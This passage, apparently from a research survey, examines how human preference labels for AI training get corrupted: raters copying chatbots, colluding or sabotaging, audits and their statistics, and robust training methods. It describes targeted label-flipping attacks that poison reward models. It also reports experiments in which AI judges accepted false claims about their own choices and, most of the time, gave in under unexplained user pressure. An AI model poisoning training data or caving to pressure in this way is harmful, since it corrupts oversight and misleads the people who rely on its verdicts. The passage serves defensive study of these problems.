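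The developer doesn't need AI answers for every item. With 15% of raters copying, the score beat ordinary correlated agreement in all but one case when AI answers were available for half of the items, and a fifth was sometimes enough. A developer who doesn't know which chatbot raters use can calculate the score once for each likely model and keep the lowest. Zhang and colleagues worry less about copiers who all use different models, because their answers should be less alike and therefore easier to spot as outliers. But those answers may still be too similar for this to be fully reassuring, since Kohli found that nine models from seven companies supplied only about two independent votes.

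The method also assumes that people are better judges than chatbots. If chatbots become much more accurate than people, the agreement that remains within a group may come largely from mistakes that people share, and the score would reward raters for making them.

### Raters who combine their own view with the chatbot's

The weak assumption offers no protection against a rater who forms an opinion, looks at the chatbot's answer and then decides what to report. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which doing this raises the raters' scores. With one choice of numbers, two honest raters match on 90% of the items in a group and score 0.28. If each rater instead reports "no" only when their own opinion and their chatbot's answer are both "no", and "yes" otherwise, they match on every item and score 0.32.

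The paper describes such strategies as complex and impractical, and closer to malice than to laziness. That seems right for this rule, which the raters would have to work out and adopt together. But a conscientious rater who asks a chatbot for a second opinion, and defers to it when unsure, also combines their own judgment with the chatbot's. The guarantee for naive strategies does not cover this rater either, although the behaviour is neither complex nor malicious. Zhang and colleagues conclude that detecting every form of cheating may require substantial checking against known answers, which peer prediction was meant to avoid.

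The theory does not cover deliberate sabotage. Shnayder and colleagues assume that raters care about their answers only because of the payment, which excludes someone who lies about a restaurant to bring it customers. A saboteur who reversed every answer would have a negative score and eventually stand out, but one who reversed only the 1% of answers about a particular medicine would lose about 2% of their score.

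### Coordinating on something cheap

Raters could coordinate in this way long before chatbots existed. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) points out that anyone can see an essay's length at a glance. If raters agree to answer "yes" to the longer half of the responses, they match on every item and in half of the mixed pairs, so they score 0.5 without reading the responses, compared with 0.115 for careful work. Conditioning on a chatbot's answers doesn't help if those answers are unrelated to length. The developer could also group items by length, but would first have to guess which feature the raters were using.

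Gao and colleagues prove that no scoring rule based only on raters' answers can rule out raters using some easy-to-spot feature instead of judging, unless the rule's designer knows in advance what pattern honest answers should follow. If honest judgements and the feature produce the same statistical pattern of answers, the rule has to pay the same for both, and raters who use the feature also save the effort of judging.

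One response is to check some labels against a trusted person's judgement. Gao and colleagues found that, for every peer-scoring mechanism they knew of, adding peer scores to these checks never reduced the checking needed to make honesty the most attractive option, and could increase it. This contradicts Dasgupta and Ghosh, who had dismissed simple random checks as wasteful.

Suppose half of the responses contain errors, and the developer pays raters $50 for each checked label that is right. Reading carefully raises the chance of being right from 50% to 80%, which adds $15 to the expected pay for a checked label. If the effort of reading carefully costs a rater $2.25 per label, the developer can make it worthwhile by checking 15% of labels and paying a flat sum for the rest. Now suppose the developer replaces the flat sum with $20 per point of correlated agreement on the unchecked labels.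 Raters who all judge by response length earn $10 on each of these labels, while raters who all read carefully earn $3.60. The group is then better off judging by length unless the developer checks at least about 40% of labels.

This comparison sets a demanding standard, because honesty must beat every arrangement that raters might adopt together. Under peer prediction, a rater who expects the others to be honest has a reason to be honest even without checks. Hundreds of strangers may also find it hard to agree on a rule about length. But copying a chatbot requires no such agreement, so the objection is stronger now than it was in 2016.

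Experiments with people have given mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers. Shnayder and colleagues note that one of the encouraging studies offered many possible answers, which makes coordination harder. Participants can coordinate more easily when they answer a yes/no question or choose between two responses.

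It is unclear whether any large labelling company pays raters by such scores. A company would have reason to hesitate, because pay would depend partly on chance and on the behaviour of colleagues the rater never meets. Using the scores to choose whose work to inspect avoids both problems, but it removes most of the incentive for honest work unless raters expect the inspections to affect their pay or jobs. Researchers have also begun to apply peer prediction to AI systems. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores a model's answers by how well they help a second model predict a third model's answers. Models that make the same errors could cause the same problem as raters who use the same chatbot.

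## Audits, reviewers and evidence of how a label was made

Agreement scores can help identify whose work to inspect, but someone still has to inspect it. Reviewers, who are often contractors too, grade other people's labels before the developer receives them. In an audit, someone the developer trusts checks a sample of finished labels, ideally by answering the same questions without seeing the original answers. Developers and vendors can also keep records of how each label was made, such as how long the rater took and whether they pasted text.

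### What each check can reveal

The table compares these checks, and two others, against the four conditions of label integrity.

| Check | Right person | Did the task | Sincere answer | Record unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer grades the label | No | Sometimes, from the justification | Rarely | No |
| Trusted person answers again | No | Only from many labels by one rater | Only from many labels by one rater | No |
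| Time, typing and copying records | Sometimes, if habits change | Often | No | No |
| Repeated identity checks | Yes, at the moment of the check | No | No | No |
| Comparison with a copy saved when the rater answered | No | No | No | Yes |

Sincerity is the hardest condition to check, because a saboteur who reads both responses for ten minutes and then picks the worse one leaves the same process record as a careful rater.

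Reviewers may not improve accuracy if they are no better than the raters. Suppose a reviewer is right 80% of the time on yes/no questions, like the five raters, and overwrites every label they disagree with. The final labels are then the reviewer's own answers, so accuracy stays at 80%. A second review doesn't necessarily help. If two reviewers each independently catch 60% of wrong labels, 16% of the wrong labels get through, but up to 40% do if both reviewers look for the same warning signs.

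Reviewers may also approve bad work because rejecting it causes trouble. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, found that some Mechanical Turk workers labelled posts without reading them, although everyone hired had an approval rating of at least 98% and at least 1,000 completed tasks. The paper attributes this to employers who approve poor work for fear of bad reviews from workers. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found that researchers routinely approved AI-assisted work for payment.

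### How many labels to audit

If a share p of labels is bad and an auditor checks n labels at random, the chance of seeing at least one bad label is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have at least a 95% chance of finding a bad label when 1% of labels are bad, an auditor needs to check 299 labels chosen at random. If 0.1% are bad, the auditor needs to check 2,995. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the fraction of labels that are bad. The size of the dataset hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. At $2.50 a label, the two audits would cost about $750 and $7,500, though trusted experts would probably charge more.

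An auditor who finds nothing wrong in 299 labels can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are bad. That is reassuring about random clicking but less so about deliberate poisoning, because researchers have manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of preference labels. At that rate, the auditor would need to check about 1,000 labels to have a 95% chance of finding even one flipped label, and finding it would still leave the rest in the dataset.

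This arithmetic holds only if the auditor recognises every bad label. If the auditor recognises only half of them, 299 checks become 598. The problem is worse when honest mistakes are common. Suppose 1% of labels are random clicks, and the other raters are right 80% of the time. Even an auditor who always knows the right answer would find about 61 wrong labels among 299, of which about 59 would be honest mistakes and only one or two would come from random clicking.

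The auditor can learn more by checking many labels from the same rater. Among 30 labels, a random clicker would have about 15 wrong and a careful rater about six. This works like a test with 30 gold questions, except that the auditor can choose the items after the rater has finished, so raters who pool their knowledge of gold questions can't predict which items will be checked.

Having an auditor answer the same question again is much less useful for checking preferences. If 60% of people prefer Response A, an auditor who gives their own preference will disagree with an honest rater 48% of the time and with a rater who clicks at random 50% of the time. On factual questions, raters who copy their answers from a chatbot can pass an audit just as they can pass gold questions, and they will appear to make no mistakes if the auditor secretly consults the same chatbot.

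### Choosing labels by risk

An auditor can find bad labels faster by looking where they are most likely to be. Suppose 100 of 10,000 labels are bad, and 60 of those are among the 1,000 that raters finished fastest. That makes 6% of the fast group bad, so an auditor who checks 49 labels from that group at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one bad label. Sampling from the whole dataset would take 299 checks to reach the same chance.

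The gain is larger for targeted corruption if the auditor guesses the target. In the earlier example of a dataset with 100,000 comparisons, saboteurs reversed 500 of the 1,000 labels about one medicine. To have a 95% chance of seeing a reversed label, an auditor would need to check 598 comparisons sampled from the whole dataset, but only five sampled from those about the medicine.

But a risk-based sample can't be treated as typical of the dataset. If an auditor found that 6% of the fast labels were bad and applied that figure to everything, the estimate would be six times too high. Checking only the fast labels would also miss the other 40 bad labels, and raters who learned that auditors targeted fast labels could wait before clicking. A developer therefore also needs some random checks to estimate the overall rate of bad labels and to catch problems nobody thought to look for.

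*Brexit Means Brexit* describes an audit prompted by low agreement among workers. Agreement was 0.746 and 0.710 in the first two batches of 1,000 posts, below the expected 0.7975. The researchers then inspected the labels by hand and found that several of the most prolific workers were choosing at random or following a fixed rule. To identify such workers, they measured how often each one matched the majority of the other seven people who labelled the same post. After they removed these workers and collected new labels, agreement rose to 0.866 and 0.908.

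The method itself produces some of the improvement, since removing people who disagree with the majority raises agreement even if they are right. The measure would also miss anyone who always answered "neither", since most posts took neither side on Brexit. The manual inspection is better evidence that these workers had not read the posts than the rise in agreement is.

### What process records show

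*In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes Crowd_Frame, a crowdsourcing tool that logs each worker's internet address, clicks and keyboard shortcuts, and records their mouse position every tenth of a second. An internet address might show that someone is using a supposedly Italian account from Kenya, although a VPN can hide this. Several accounts at one address might belong to one person or to different members of a family.

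According to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, very even typing or perfectly straight mouse movements may mean that software is entering the text, though newer models already vary their mouse movements. The paper also suggests recording how often people switch to another window, as a sign of outside help. That would be hard to interpret on a project like NVIDIA's, where raters were allowed to search the web. And no record of activity on a rater's computer would show that they had photographed the task and asked a chatbot on their phone.

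The time a rater spends on a label is the simplest record of how it was made, and one of the easiest to fake. If a rater spends one minute on a comparison that should take ten, they probably didn't read both responses. But a recorded time of ten minutes doesn't show that they did, because they may have spent nine of those minutes doing something else.

A more demanding method records how raters read. For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), researchers built an interface that reveals only a small window of text around the mouse, so raters have to move the mouse across a response to read it. The log records whether they uncovered both responses, but not whether they understood them. Of 68 people who completed a survey after a pilot, 20 mentioned the mouse tracking. Eight liked it, sometimes because it helped them concentrate, and seven disliked it because it slowed them down. The researchers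 recommend paying raters for the extra time. Volunteers in a short pilot may tolerate the interface better than raters who would have to use it all day.

Some tracking of raters seems unlikely to improve label quality by identifying careless work. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, reports that the privacy group noyb accuses Scale AI of sharing details about raters with TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook through tools normally used for advertising. The group also alleges that Scale AI never answered workers' requests for their own data. Scale AI denies the claims. If the allegation about data requests is true, a worker accused of cheating would have trouble checking the evidence.

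### Secret grounds and false accusations

The internal document Cox quotes, which bans reviewers on OpenAI projects from using AI, also explains how they should judge whether a contractor used it. They must not use AI detectors, which the document calls unreliable. They must not tell contractors why they suspect AI, because "It is easier for them to hide if they know what you look for." They should also "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue."

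Contractors told Cox that the signs of AI use include repeated words, certain punctuation, such as too many dashes, and finishing very quickly. Reviewers also post examples in Slack channels and ask colleagues, "Is this AI?" One contractor said the answer is usually yes.

The ban on AI use by reviewers makes sense, since a reviewer who asked a chatbot would probably repeat the mistakes of a rater who had done the same. Keeping the signs secret is also reasonable, as is hiding gold questions. But an honest contractor can't answer an accusation without knowing what it is based on, and someone with a formal writing style might show several of the signs. The instruction to judge the overall pattern helps only if the signs are independent, and repeated words and heavy punctuation could both come from one person's normal way of writing.

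Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations on a large project. Suppose 500 of 10,000 contractors use AI, and a weekly review catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 2% of honest contractors. In the first week, reviewers would flag 400 AI users and 190 honest people. If the same 10,000 people stayed for ten weeks and the mistakes were independent from week to week, reviewers would flag about 1,740 honest people at least once, more than three times the number of people who actually use AI. (If the mistakes came from writing style, fewer people would face suspicion, but the same ones would face it repeatedly.)

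A second opinion could prevent most of these mistakes. If two reviewers with those error rates judged independently, and people were flagged only when both suspected AI, one week's review would catch 320 AI users and wrongly flag about four honest people. But asking colleagues on Slack doesn't provide an independent second opinion if the question suggests the answer.

Records of ChatGPT use are stronger evidence than writing style, but they can still be misinterpreted. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* examined exchanges with ChatGPT from people doing paid research tasks. An automated classifier and the lead author agreed on whether ChatGPT had contributed to the answers in only 88% of 100 sampled tasks. The classifier also marked 73 AI-assisted submissions as coming from tasks that explicitly prohibited AI. The researchers could confirm the ban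 in only 61 of them, so an employer who relied on the classifier would have accused some people of breaking a rule that may not have existed.

Leaked Scale AI files listed some contractors as "mistakenly banned". According to TechRepublic, the files also included spreadsheets that marked people as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating". Anyone with the link could open these documents, and some were editable, so the company's records of who had cheated were open to tampering too. TechRepublic doesn't give the number of mistaken bans, and judging the accuracy of the company's decisions would also require the number of justified ones. After the leak, Scale AI said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing such documents publicly.

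A banned rater loses income, and the developer may lose good labels. Bitter (2026), in *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours*, reports that contractors complain of opaque dismissals. A vendor could let banned raters appeal to someone who has seen the evidence but took no part in the original decision. It could also tell them enough to respond, such as which tasks looked suspicious, without publishing every sign that reviewers look for.

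### Raters who defended choices they had not made

A developer could try to catch altered labels by showing raters their recorded answers and asking for confirmation or an explanation. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people would notice a wrong record. The experiment adapts earlier research on "choice blindness", in which people picked the more attractive of two faces and the researchers secretly swapped the pictures. Participants noticed only 13% of those swaps at the time.

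Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific, and each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from a public Anthropic dataset. After some of the choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the participant to justify the choice. For four of the 20 pairs, the page showed the response the participant had rejected. The page did not include the other response or an identifying letter such as A or B.

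The 50 participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported. Thirty-nine participants reported none of their four. One person had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and this person praised it for being "specific and accurate".

The 91% figure measures swaps that people did not report, and some participants may have noticed more than they said. Wu used AI models to classify the justifications and checked the classifications by hand:

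| What the justification referred to | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The participant said the response was not the one they chose | 18 | 9.0% |
| Details from the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details from the swapped response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

Nine participants who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have been reluctant to contradict the website, or realised only when the questions prompted them. Either way, the altered labels would have stayed in the dataset.

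The experiment may exaggerate the problem for professional raters. Wu acknowledges that commercial tools often keep both responses on the screen, which would make a swap easier to spot. The participants' preferences may also have been weak, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. But close comparisons are common in preference data, and people would probably find those hardest to remember.

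Asking raters to confirm their labels is therefore a poor way to find out whether someone has altered them. A developer would do better to save a copy of each label when the rater clicks, keep it where reviewers and database staff can't edit it, and later compare it with the label in the dataset. To test the rater's judgement, the developer can repeat the question without showing the earlier answer.

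Justifications are somewhat more useful, especially if a reviewer compares them with both responses. In Wu's experiment, raters explicitly objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, and another 69 justifications described the original choice, so a reviewer might have spotted up to 87 swaps. But 42 justifications would have supported the false record. A fluent explanation is weak evidence that the recorded choice is the rater's own, so it is better to collect the explanation with the choice, while both responses are visible.

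### AI judges under false attribution and pressure

Wu then asked whether AI judges would be more reliable. Fifteen models from eight companies each compared 200 pairs and explained their choices. In the next message, the experimenter calmly said the model had chosen the other option and asked it to elaborate. Nine of the models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

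Most of the models did far better than the human participants, but the test was easier for them because their earlier answer was still in the conversation. In another version, the models first gave only a letter, with no explanation, and four of the fifteen accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu concludes that some models compare the claim with their earlier explanation instead of re-examining the responses. Six models, however, rarely accepted the false claim in either version.

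Pressure had a much larger effect. This time the experimenter correctly stated the model's choice, then said, without giving a reason, that the other response was much better and suggested reconsidering. Across 13 models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. Wu excluded the other two models because a coding error had mixed pressure with a false claim about their choice.

When a user pushes back on a chatbot's choice between two similar responses, the chatbot may change its answer without having forgotten it. Its developers may have intended it to defer to the user, and a person might do the same for an employer. Many of the models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were small or are now well behind the best available, so the rates may not apply to current judges. The result still matters for audits, because a judge that gives in to whoever disagrees with it can't provide an independent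 check.

Developers can avoid much of this problem by giving an AI judge the two responses in a new conversation, without the recorded label or anyone's opinion of it. They can also swap the order of the responses and see whether the verdict changes. Even then, the judge may still share errors with raters who copy from a similar model, and its verdict is still not a human preference. AI judges seem better suited to choosing which labels a person should inspect than to replacing that person.

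### What official rules require

The European Union and China have begun to regulate how developers label training data, but neither imposes a general duty to audit labels for integrity. *Article 10* of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage their training and test data, including its annotation and labelling, in a way that suits the system's purpose. It doesn't specify how many labels to check or who should check them. A developer could reasonably use audits to comply, but could also choose other methods.

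The requirement covers only high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, so it doesn't apply to every chatbot trained on preference labels. *EU AI Act Training Data*, a guide from the data-labeling company Humans in the Loop, gives 2 December 2027 as the requirement's start date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III.

China's market regulator, SAMR, has issued a standard for labelling the data that trains generative AI, *GB/T 45674-2025* (2025), which explicitly covers preference labels. It distinguishes the people who produce labels from the reviewers who control label quality, and it also provides for arbitrators and supervisors. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025, but it is recommended, not compulsory.

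An earlier draft, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications*, has sections on selecting, training and managing raters and on verifying their labels. The centre's overview, *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, says that China's standards call for rigorous labelling and sampling, largely out of concern that AI might produce content the Communist Party objects to. It also says it is unclear how far companies will follow them. A check designed to prevent such content could confirm that a label follows the rules without establishing who made it or whether they read the responses.

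## How much corruption training can absorb

Some corrupted labels will get past every check, so a developer also needs to know how many training can tolerate. That depends heavily on whether the bad labels fall at random or an attacker chose where to put them. Here ε is the share of labels that are the opposite of what an honest rater would have chosen or, in an attack, the share that the attacker can set at will.

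### Random flips

Suppose an honest rater prefers Response A with probability p, and each label has a chance ε of recording the opposite choice. A then wins in the records with probability

(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε) × (p − ½)

Random flips therefore multiply the margin over one half by 1 − 2ε. The same formula applies to yes/no questions with a right answer. The table shows the effect on the five raters who are each right 80% of the time, and how many times more labels a developer needs to detect the smaller margin.

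| Labels reversed (ε) | A rater's recorded answers are right | Majority of five is right | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 94.2% | 1 |
| 10% | 74% | 88.6% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 68% | 80.9% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 62% | 71.7% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 56% | 61.1% | 25 times |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

The last column is 1/(1 − 2ε)². Random variation in a recorded percentage shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a margin half as large takes four times as many labels. The rule is approximate and works best when preferences are close. At 30%, the panel would need about 40 raters instead of five to get back to 94.2%.

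Random clicks match the honest answer half the time, so if 20% of labels are random clicks, ε is only 10%. A project that needed 40,000 honest labels would then need 62,500, which at $2.50 per label raises the cost from $100,000 to about $156,000. A developer could reasonably decide to pay the difference instead of finding every spammer.

Extra labels show which response people prefer, but the reward model still understates how strongly they prefer it. If 10% of labels are flipped at random (ε = 10%), no response can win more than 90% of recorded comparisons, even if everyone prefers it. The gap between the two responses' reward scores shrinks from 0.41 to 0.32 when 60% of people share a preference, and from 4.6 to 2.1 when 99% do. Random flips therefore do most to weaken the preferences on which nearly everyone agrees, which may include some of the most important ones for safety.

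A developer who knows ε can correct for this. The correction is popular in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more likely the model has become to write it since this training began, then applies the usual formula to the difference between two scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected version as

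corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss for the recorded choice − ε × loss for the opposite choice) / (1 − 2ε)

Training tries to reduce a quantity called the loss. Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on honest labels. The same idea works on percentages. If A wins 74% of recorded comparisons and the flip rate ε is 10%, A's true share is (0.74 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 80%. But a developer who wrongly assumed a flip rate of 20% would get 90%. Dividing by 1 − 2ε also magnifies random variation, so the correction doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

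With enough data, reward models can learn from very noisy labels. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless answer, and the trend that the paper's theory predicts still appeared, though slightly less clearly. The paper suggests that noise only increases the number of comparisons needed. However, the noise came from the Bradley-Terry formula, so it was most common where two responses were nearly equal, and real corruption may not follow that pattern.

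### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Wu, whose participants defended choices they had not made, also tested how such labels affect reward models. Wu reversed the labels on 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training comparisons in the Anthropic dataset and trained two reward models on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Wu then tested the models on 8,552 comparisons that kept their original labels.

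Reversing some of the labels had little effect on accuracy. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. It fell to chance, a drop of 17.4 points, only at 50%. The average margin by which the preferred response outscored the other shrank much faster. Wu estimates that this margin halved when 16.3% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one.

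Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and random flips rarely change that when the preference is clear. But even with 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model chose a different response from the cleanly trained model on 11% of test pairs, though some verdicts would probably change between any two training runs. Its scores also followed superficial features more closely. The correlation between its scores and response length rose from 0.16 on the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed.

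A developer who tracks only accuracy would therefore probably miss this much corruption. Wu detected it statistically at every level by comparing several corrupted models with several clean ones, but a developer rarely has a clean version for comparison. Wu also recalls a real scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that went unnoticed for months after release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

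The estimate for the larger model is uncertain because Wu tested no rate between 30% and 50%, so it depends on the shape of the fitted curve. If a model fitted the recorded choices exactly, reversing 32.6% of labels would leave at most 35% of any lead, not half, though real models don't fit exactly. Wu also estimates that 10–15% of the dataset's labels were wrong before any were reversed, so roughly a quarter of all labels were wrong when the smaller model's lead halved.

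Wu also reversed 30% of the labels in two selective ways. Reversing the pairs with the smallest score differences nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing those with the largest differences left it mostly intact. Wu's explanation is that close calls supply much of what a reward model learns. Reversing a clear verdict is a bigger mistake, so the opposite result would have been just as plausible, and the finding needs repeating on other data. If it holds, the most damaging reversals would also be the hardest for audits to catch, because a wrong label on a close call looks most like an honest difference of opinion.

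To test whether a weaker signal affects the text users see, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, had each reward model pick the best, and used the cleanly trained model to judge the picks. With 50% of labels reversed, the reward model's picks were no better than random ones. Its own scores still rose as it had more answers to choose from, which would have looked like improvement to a developer.

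Wu did not train a language model against the corrupted scores, and commercial reward models are usually larger than Wu's. Earlier studies seem to disagree about how much random flipping matters. Wu cites one in which reward models looked robust to flip rates below 30–40%, while *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites another in which a 10% increase in flips could lower the trained model's win rate by 30%. These findings could both be right, because a reward model can still rank most pairs correctly after it has become much less effective for training.

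### Corruption that someone chooses

Buying more labels compensates for random flips but not for deliberate ones. Suppose 60% of people prefer Response A to Response B. If labels are flipped at random, A stays ahead until half of them are flipped. But an attacker who switches slightly more than 10% of the labels on this question from A to B puts B ahead, however many labels there are.

Random noise also reduces the number of labels an attacker must change. If a quarter of the honest labels had already flipped at random, A's recorded share would be 55%, and the attacker would need to change only slightly more than 5%. In *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) study a version of this problem in which a system flips some labels on purpose to protect raters' privacy. They show that an attack is harder to withstand after the flipping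 than before it, because the flipping then weakens only the honest labels and not the attacker's. If half of the raters clicked at random, that would help an attacker as much as privacy flips to a quarter of the labels.

Theorists usually study the worst case, an attacker who inspects the entire dataset and then changes up to a share ε of it in any way. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) even allows the attacker to rewrite the responses. A guarantee against this attacker also covers a saboteur who knows far less, a group of colluders, and careless raters whose mistakes happen to coincide.

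These guarantees limit the loss, meaning how much less true reward the trained model earns than a good alternative would. The limit depends on coverage, which is roughly how much the comparisons reveal about each feature that matters. Suppose accuracy and warmth both matter, but nearly all comparisons pit an accurate response against an inaccurate one of equal warmth. An attacker who controls the few remaining comparisons can then decide what the model learns about warmth. Mandal and colleagues prove the following limits:

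| Coverage | Guaranteed loss grows roughly with | Effect on the limit of cutting ε from 4% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons vary widely in every feature | ε | Divides it by 2.8 |
| Weaker coverage, measured by a "generalised coverage ratio" | √ε | Divides it by 2 |
| Weaker coverage, measured by a "relative condition number" | ε^¼ | Divides it by 1.4 |

(The exact term in the first row is ε × e^√ln(1/ε), which is why the limit falls by less than a factor of four.)

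To achieve the first limit, the method fits a reward model, sets aside the share ε of labels that fit worst, refits the model to the rest, and repeats. A drawback is that when opinion is divided, it also sets aside labels from honest people with unusual views.

Zhou and colleagues criticised gaps in the proofs of an earlier version, and the limits above come from the July 2026 revision. Even if the proofs are now sound, the limits are of little use for an actual language model. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and they grow with the number of features. The √ε limit, for example, is multiplied by the number of features to the power 1.5. With 1,000 features and 1% corruption, it exceeds 3,000 before other constants are included, but the largest possible loss for a single-step task in the same setting is about 63. The theory is more useful for showing that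 varied data makes a given amount of corruption less harmful.

In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) obtain similar rates when several agents learn together. They say they know of no comparable method for estimating rewards outside a family of models closely related to weighted sums. Neural reward models fall outside that family.

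Corrupted labels can do more damage when a developer is trying to avoid rare disasters. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) consider a system that learns from one comparison at a time while an attacker flips at most a fixed number of labels. The guaranteed penalty grows in proportion to that number. If the developer cares only about the worst 5% of outcomes, the penalty can be 20 times larger, because the attacker's errors may all fall in that 5%. Their method gives less weight to comparisons about which the system knows little, and sets each weight before seeing the label.

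### What robust training methods assume

Newer training methods try to cope with bad labels without assuming every label is equally likely to be wrong. Xu and colleagues use the random-flip formula but estimate a separate error probability ε for each comparison from features such as the length of the responses. If the estimated ε exceeds 50%, the label counts as evidence for the opposite choice.

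They tested this by flipping labels according to a rule based on features of the responses, so that some comparisons were much more likely to be mislabeled than others. The table shows how often a small model, Pythia-1B, then picked the better response in clean test data from UltraFeedback.

| Training method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
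| DPO corrected with one flip rate | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| Flip-aware DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

At 40% corruption, correcting with a single rate was worse than doing nothing. The flip-aware method was almost unaffected, and it also did best on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. At 40%, it beat the next-best method by 17 points on accuracy but by less than 3 points on win rate, which measures the quality of the text that Pythia-1B wrote.

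The test also suited the method, because the flips followed the kind of pattern it is designed to detect. Xu and colleagues prove that their method recovers the right preferences if it has the right model of which labels flip. If a saboteur reverses the labels on answers about one medicine, those flips don't depend on response length. Adding the subject as a feature wouldn't be enough either, because the developer still couldn't tell a saboteur from a public that really prefers those answers.

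Training methods designed to handle noisy labels can do harm if they make wrong assumptions about the noise. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels so that shorter responses tended to win. When 20% or more of the labels were flipped, one such method did worse than ordinary DPO.

Other methods use the model being trained to assess the labels. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses it to estimate whether each label is correct, reversed or effectively a tie, and adjusts the training accordingly. Across 57 tests, the resulting models won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with models trained with ordinary DPO, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method, but they lost to ordinary DPO in some tests. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each label a weight between 0 (reverse it) and 1 (trust it), with ½ meaning ignore it. With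 10–30% of labels flipped at the start, the resulting model still outperformed one trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels.

Luo and colleagues also prove how little a single label can reveal. Suppose the developer somehow knew the true scores, and a label was as likely to be reversed as not. Even the best possible test for a reversal would be wrong with probability

1 / (1 + e^|lead|)

The test's error rate is the chance that an honest rater would go against the majority. If 80% of people prefer A, a label favouring B might be a reversal or might come from one of the other 20%, so the test is wrong 20% of the time. Identifying every reversal in 100,000 comparisons would require leads of around 11.5 or higher, where only about one honest rater in 100,000 would disagree with the majority. No method can identify every reversal among close calls that have only one label each.

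These methods also need most labels to be honest. In Luo and colleagues' method, reversing every label and every weight produces an equally good fit, so the data can't show which version is right. The method starts from an ordinary DPO model, which amounts to assuming most labels are correct. Agreement models have the same problem when most raters reverse their answers.

A developer can also limit the damage from bad labels without identifying them. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) calculate how much reversing each label would affect training. This effect depends on the two responses being compared, not on the label. They then remove the most influential comparisons or give them less weight. The developer has to supply an upper limit on the number of reversed labels. If the limit is too low, the method's guarantee no longer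 holds, and if it is too high, the method discards good data.

With 48,000 of 160,000 labels flipped, how well this defence worked depended on the attack. When the flips fell on the most influential comparisons, removing those comparisons reduced the distance between the trained model and one trained on clean labels from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attacker chose flips to steer the model towards a particular behaviour, the best version of the defence left the distance only 9% smaller than a simpler safeguard did. When fewer labels were flipped, the harm from losing data could outweigh the benefit. The proofs cover only simple models, and Yang and colleagues call their 30% flip rate a severe stress test.

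Evidence from outside the corrupted dataset helps most. In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026), the method that held up best when up to 40% of labels were flipped relied on a separate reward model that the corrupted labels had not affected. A developer using this method has to trust the data that trained the reward model.

### When most raters are dishonest

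A developer with a little trusted evidence can in principle cope even if most raters collude. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) proves this for a buyer who wants to find the best items in a large collection. A share α of the raters is honest. The rest may give any ratings, coordinate with one another, and know exactly how the honest raters behave. The buyer does not know who is honest but rates a small number of items personally.

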